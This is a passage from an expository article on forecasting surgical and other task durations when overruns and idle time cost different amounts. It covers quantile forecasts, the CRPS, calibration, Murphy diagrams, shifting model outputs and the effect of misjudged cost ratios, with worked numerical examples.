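The hospital may need longer or shorter reservations on a busy day, depending on whether delays or empty rooms do more harm. It can look up either time without changing the model. A dispatcher could likewise plan courier journeys using a higher quantile of journey time on evenings when one late delivery delays several others.

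The distribution also helps with questions about several tasks at once. *Integrated Framework for Long-term Elective Surgery Management under Uncertainty* combines the distributions of successive operations to find how many will fit in a block of room time. For example, suppose a 480-minute block is filled with operations like the one above, with no cleaning time, and another operation starts only if at least 119 minutes remain, which is the two-thirds quantile. The chance of doing at least four operations is then about 71 per cent, and at least five about 22 per cent. A planner who knew only the mean of 108 minutes would expect four, but could not tell how often the fourth would have to be cancelled.

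All of this depends on the forecast distribution being right. *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* avoids relying on a fully specified distribution because hospitals find one hard to validate. Anyone who does rely on a full distribution needs a way to score it.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The usual score for a distribution is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $F$ is the forecast distribution, $q_\tau$ its $\tau$-quantile, $y$ the actual duration and $L_\tau$ the quantile loss, then

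$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_0^\infty\bigl(F(t)-\mathbf 1\{y\le t\}\bigr)^2dt=2\int_0^1L_\tau(q_\tau,y)\,d\tau.$$

The first integral compares, at every time $t$, the forecast probability that the task has ended by then with the outcome, which is 1 if it had ended and 0 if not. The second expresses the same score as twice the average quantile loss over all levels. The score is in minutes, and lower is better. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, it equals the absolute error.

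Many models produce only a few quantiles. For these models, *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) approximates the CRPS by weighting each quantile loss by the width of the range of quantile levels it represents. The table applies these weights to the example forecast when the operation takes 150 minutes.

| Level | Predicted quantile | Quantile loss | Weight |
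|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.8 | 4.9 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 76.4 | 18.4 | 0.225 |
| 0.50 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 131.0 | 14.3 | 0.225 |
| 0.95 | 193.1 | 2.2 | 0.100 |

Twice the weighted sum is 28.6 minutes, which is below the exact CRPS of 29.4 because the five weights add up to only 0.9 and leave out the extreme levels.

Suppose a second forecaster has the same median but is overconfident, with a log standard deviation of 0.2. The overconfident forecast scores better for an operation of 105 minutes, 5.2 against 9.8, but worse for one of 150 minutes, 37.0 against 29.4. If the true log standard deviation is 0.4, the overconfident forecaster averages 26.1 over many operations and the correct one averages 24.1. Both would have the same mean absolute error because their medians are identical.

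The CRPS is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. Proper scores are the equivalent, for distributions, of consistent scores. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, in order to emphasise important cases, makes it improper, as *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) explains. The weighted squared errors in the first section have the same problem. An extreme version is to score only the operations that turned out long, which favours whoever always forecasts long operations. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) calls the problem the "forecaster's dilemma".

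There are two safe ways to add weights. The threshold-weighted CRPS puts the weight inside the first integral, for example to count only times after the end of the shift. The quantile-weighted CRPS puts it inside the second, to count some quantile levels more than others. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes the quantile version as generally less useful, because it emphasizes parts of the forecast distribution rather than particular outcomes.

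That argument works well for rainstorms, where the outcome itself is dangerous, but less well for schedules with uncertain prices. At prices $u$ and $o$, an error costs $(u+o)$ times the quantile loss at level $u/(u+o)$. The average cost over many days with different prices is therefore an average of quantile losses, weighted by how often each cost ratio occurs and how high the prices are. Ordinary CRPS gives half its weight to levels below 0.5, where idle time costs more than an overrun. A hospital whose ratio always lies between 2 and 9 would do better to average the quantile losses between levels 0.67 and 0.9.

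*LLM-SAA* (2026) uses the worst case instead of an average. For each cost ratio, it divides the lowest possible expected cost by the expected cost of the decision the forecast leads to, then keeps the smallest result. At a cost ratio of 9, the overconfident forecaster reserves 129 minutes instead of 167 and incurs an expected cost of 122 instead of 96, so the result is 0.79. At a cost ratio of 3, the result is 0.94. The result falls towards zero as the cost ratio rises, so a hospital using this score would have to limit it to cost ratios that could occur in practice.

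### Checking calibration

A forecast is calibrated if events given a probability of 90 per cent happen about 90 per cent of the time. For durations, one can check this by counting how many tasks finish within their predicted quantile, as in the first section, and repeating the count at several quantile levels. The overconfident forecaster fails this check, as only 74 per cent of operations would finish within the predicted 0.9-quantile.

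Surgical predictions can also be systematically too long. *Generalisable prediction model of surgical case duration* (2025), a study of 63,206 operations, tested its model on held-out groups of cases and fitted a line relating the log of the actual duration to the log of the prediction. Ideally the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. For one site's cases in 2021, the intercept was −0.894 and the slope 1.134. If the durations are in minutes, operations predicted to take 100 minutes typically took about 76. The lines for 2022 and 2023 give about 80. A distribution centred on such predictions would lead the hospital to reserve too much time at every cost ratio, until someone corrected it with local data.

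A forecaster who gives every operation the hospital's overall distribution can pass the calibration check, but narrower calibrated forecasts are more useful. The CRPS rewards both calibration and narrowness. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) splits the average CRPS into parts, one of which measures miscalibration. If that part is large, correcting the existing forecasts may help more than collecting better data about each task.

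### Murphy diagrams

Suppose the hospital has chosen the 0.75-quantile, and two vendors supply predictions of it. Quantile loss is one of many consistent scores for that quantile, and another might rank the vendors differently. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows how to compare predictions under all of these scores at once.

They proved that every consistent score for a quantile is a weighted sum of elementary scores, one for each threshold $\theta$. For a prediction $x$ and an actual duration $y$, the elementary score is

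$$S_{\tau,\theta}(x,y)=\begin{cases}1-\tau & \text{if } y\le\theta<x,\\ \tau & \text{if } x\le\theta<y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Ehm and colleagues interpret this as a bet on whether the outcome will exceed $\theta$, which in a schedule could be the length of a gap. The penalty is $1-\tau$ for ruling out a task that would have fitted and $\tau$ for letting in one that overruns. It applies whenever the prediction and the outcome fall on opposite sides of $\theta$, regardless of the size of the error.

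A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score against $\theta$. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good under every consistent score for the quantile. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the score. The area under each curve is the ordinary average quantile loss.

For a small example, take two tasks that last 50 and 200 minutes, and two forecasters of the 0.75-quantile.

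| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 60 and 175 | 90 and 190 |
| Elementary score at 75 minutes | 0 | 0.125 |
| Elementary score at 180 minutes | 0.375 | 0 |
| Quantile loss in minutes | 10.6 | 8.8 |
| Quantile loss on logarithms | 0.073 | 0.093 |

B has the lower quantile loss in minutes and A has the lower loss on the log scale, although both scores are consistent for the same quantile. The rankings differ because A is better for thresholds between 60 and 90 minutes and B is better for thresholds between 175 and 190, as the diagram shows. A department that mostly fills 75-minute gaps should prefer A, while one that worries about running past 180 minutes should prefer B.

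Ehm and colleagues found such a crossing in forecasts of American inflation over 129 quarters. A survey of professional forecasters did better at low thresholds, and a survey of consumers did better at high ones, possibly because the consumers' forecasts were more accurate during the high inflation before 1992. The uncertainty bands around the difference included zero at every threshold, so the crossing may be due to chance.

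Their comparison of two methods for forecasting the 0.9-quantile of wind speed was more decisive. Over 5,136 hours, the wind stayed below the forecast 89.7 per cent of the time for the first method and 90.9 per cent for the second, so both were well calibrated. But the first method covered nearly the same share of outcomes with lower forecasts, which averaged 9.2 metres per second against the second's 9.7. The Murphy diagram also favoured the first method.

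A Murphy diagram keeps $\tau$ fixed and varies the threshold, so it does not show what happens when the cost ratio changes. A new ratio changes $\tau$ and therefore the quantile that the forecasters should supply. To show the effect of this change, one can plot the average cost against the ratio, as Hernández-Orallo (2012) suggests in *A graphical analysis of cost-sensitive regression problems*. The CRPS combines the two views. If the Murphy diagrams for every quantile level are placed side by side, their curves form a surface, and the volume under it is half the CRPS.

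### Shifting the output of an existing model

A hospital without a forecast distribution can still respond to a new cost ratio by changing the constant margin described in the first section. If costs are linear, the margin with the lowest total cost on past cases is the one that makes predictions too long for a share $u/(u+o)$ of them.

Hernández-Orallo gives the errors of three small models on ten examples. The table shows each model's score when underprediction counts four times as much as overprediction, both for the original predictions and after adding the best constant, chosen with hindsight, to each model's predictions.

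| Model | MSE | MAE | Total cost | Total cost after the best shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 25.3 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.99 | 24.9 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 1.16 | 15.3 | 15.3 |

Before any adjustment, model 3 has the lowest cost despite having the largest errors, because it already overpredicts eight examples in ten. Model 1 has a lower cost than model 3 only when the cost ratio is below 1.76. Without the shift, model 2 does not have the lowest cost at any ratio, but with it, model 2 has a lower cost than both of the others. Anyone who plans to adjust predictions should therefore compare the models after adjustment.

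Hernández-Orallo also proved that if you plot total underprediction against total overprediction for every possible shift, the area over the curve is proportional to the variance of the errors. A model's average error doesn't affect this area, since a shift can remove it. Because the variance summarises performance over all shifts, the model with the lowest variance may not be the best at a particular cost ratio. Model 2 has the highest variance of the three models.

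Amazon has developed a version of this method for its European delivery stations, described in *Node-Level Financial Optimization in Demand Forecasting Through Dynamic Cost Asymmetry* (Casadei, Grupp and colleagues, 2025). It forecasts parcel volume rather than duration, but the costs have the same structure. Labour costs differ between stations and change over time. German stations near Switzerland compete for workers with higher Swiss wages, and stations in Mallorca compete with hotels in the tourist season. The method estimates the cost per parcel of forecasting too low and too high at each station, shifts the forecast accordingly, and adjusts the size of the shift if the actual savings differ from the expected savings.

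Casadei and colleagues estimate from a backtest on 2024 data that the method would have saved $5.1 million, or 19.8 per cent of the $25.7 million that perfect forecasts would have saved. That percentage is plausible, because if errors are normally distributed, as the method assumes, and errors in one direction cost three times as much as errors in the other, the ideal shift removes about 20 per cent of their cost.

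A constant shift works less well when some tasks are more uncertain than others, as the routine operation in the first section showed. If uncertainty grows with the length of the task, a percentage shift works better. For lognormal durations with a log standard deviation of 0.4 and a cost ratio of 3, the best prediction is 21 per cent above the mean. This adds 7 minutes for a task with a median of half an hour and 54 minutes for one with a median of four hours.

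A formula based only on the prediction makes the same adjustment to two tasks with the same prediction, even if their uncertainty differs. In one of Hernández-Orallo's illustrations, the costs make the 0.25-quantile the best prediction. This quantile is 12.66 for a prediction of 16.28 with a standard deviation of 5.37, and 19.23 for a prediction of 21.83 with a standard deviation of 3.85. Cutting every prediction by 20 per cent gives 13.02 and 17.46, so the cut is too small for the first and much too large for the second.

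In his companion paper on reusing regression models, Hernández-Orallo tested both approaches on 20 datasets with three types of model and six cost functions. Methods that estimated a standard deviation for each case were in the statistically best group in 17 of the 18 comparisons, while methods that applied one shift or formula to all predictions were in it in 8. Most of this advantage came from auction bids, squared costs and problems where the model could decline to predict. With the linear costs that matter most here, a shared shift or formula was in the best group for all three types of model, and individual estimates were in it for two. Estimates of each case's uncertainty evidently have to be good before they beat a simple correction.

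### How much a wrong cost ratio costs

Few organisations know their cost ratio precisely. For the example operation, the next table shows how much the expected cost rises above the minimum when the hospital reserves the best time for an assumed ratio that differs from the true one.

| True ratio | Assumed 1 | Assumed 2 | Assumed 3 | Assumed 5 | Assumed 9 | Assumed 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
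| 1 | 0% | 10% | 25% | 53% | 97% | 163% |
| 3 | 23% | 3% | 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 9 | 109% | 48% | 24% | 6% | 0% | 8% |

Modest errors in the assumed cost ratio add little to the operational cost because the cost curve is flat near its minimum. If the true ratio is 3, assuming 2 or 5 adds no more than 5 per cent. An error by a factor of three adds 20 to 25 per cent, and an error by a factor of nine roughly doubles the cost. An organisation can therefore use a rough estimate of the ratio, but it shouldn't assume a ratio of 1 just because it has no estimate.

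More variable durations hardly change these percentages. The surgical model with the calibration lines above had typical errors of about 0.55 on the log scale. If the standard deviation is 0.55 and the true ratio is 3, assuming a ratio of 1 adds 22 per cent to the loss and assuming 9 adds 21 per cent. In absolute terms, the added loss from assuming 1 grows from 14 to 20 idle minutes per operation.

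The heart surgery records discussed earlier were compatible with cost ratios of both 0.6 and 2. In the example, using 0.6 when the true ratio is 2 would raise the expected cost by 25 per cent.

Sometimes the prices will be known only after the hospital has fixed the schedule. If they don't depend on how long the operation takes, the expected cost of reserving $x$ minutes is

$$E[u]\,E[\max(Y-x,0)]+E[o]\,E[\max(x-Y,0)],$$

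so the hospital should use the ratio of the average prices. Suppose an idle minute always costs 1, while a minute of overrun costs 1 on half of the days and 9 on the other half. The right ratio is then 5, and the hospital should reserve 147 minutes.

Changing the quantile each day can lower the average cost when the price of an overrun varies. With a fixed reservation of 147 minutes, the average cost is 77. If the hospital knows each day's overrun price in advance and adjusts the reservation, the average cost falls to 65, a saving of 16 per cent. If the price alternates between 2 and 4 instead, the saving is only 2 per cent.

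*Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning* (Komisarenko, 2026) also represents unknown costs by a distribution, which could come from expert opinions, but it classifies images rather than predicting durations. Among 63 candidate losses, the one that ranked in the top ten most often across 99 cost assumptions was built around nearly equal costs. Matching the training loss to the assumed costs is therefore not always the best way to keep the cost of decisions low, at least for classifiers.

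### When to train on the asymmetric loss directly

If the cost ratio barely changes, forecasting a distribution saves about 2 per cent, as in the example above, and errors in the distribution can easily cancel that saving. Even with the right median and the true ratio, the overconfident forecaster's costs are 6 per cent higher than necessary at a ratio of 3 and 27 per cent higher at a ratio of 9. A model trained on quantile loss at the required level needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and staff can check it by counting overruns.

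When data are limited, either estimating a single quantile directly or estimating the full distribution can work better. A few hundred past cases may be enough to estimate a 0.75-quantile but too few to estimate the longest 1 per cent of durations, which a full distribution also has to cover. For a very high quantile, assuming a shape such as the lognormal can help, because the many ordinary cases can then be used to estimate the rare long ones. If the assumed shape is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, however many ordinary cases there are.

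The 2023 comparison in the previous section found the same dependence on the assumed shape. In one simulation, Elmachtoub and colleagues chose stock levels for five products with normally distributed demand. They gave the forecasting model the wrong spread for most products and varied how wrong it was. When the assumed spreads were nearly right, fitting the distribution before optimising gave the lowest regret. As the spreads became less accurate, the ranking gradually reversed in favour of methods that used the decision costs directly. More data also stopped reducing the regret of the method that fitted the distribution first.

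A later paper, *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025), explains the reversal. When the assumed family of distributions is wrong, training on decision costs reduces the two largest terms in the regret.

None of these comparisons uses recorded task durations, and none changes the cost ratio after training, which is when predicting a full distribution should help most. A compromise is to train quantile models at several levels, say 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and use the one whose level best matches the current cost ratio. This keeps the simple loss and overrun check. Because the cost curve is so flat, it would also capture most of the benefit of a full distribution for ratios between 1 and 9.
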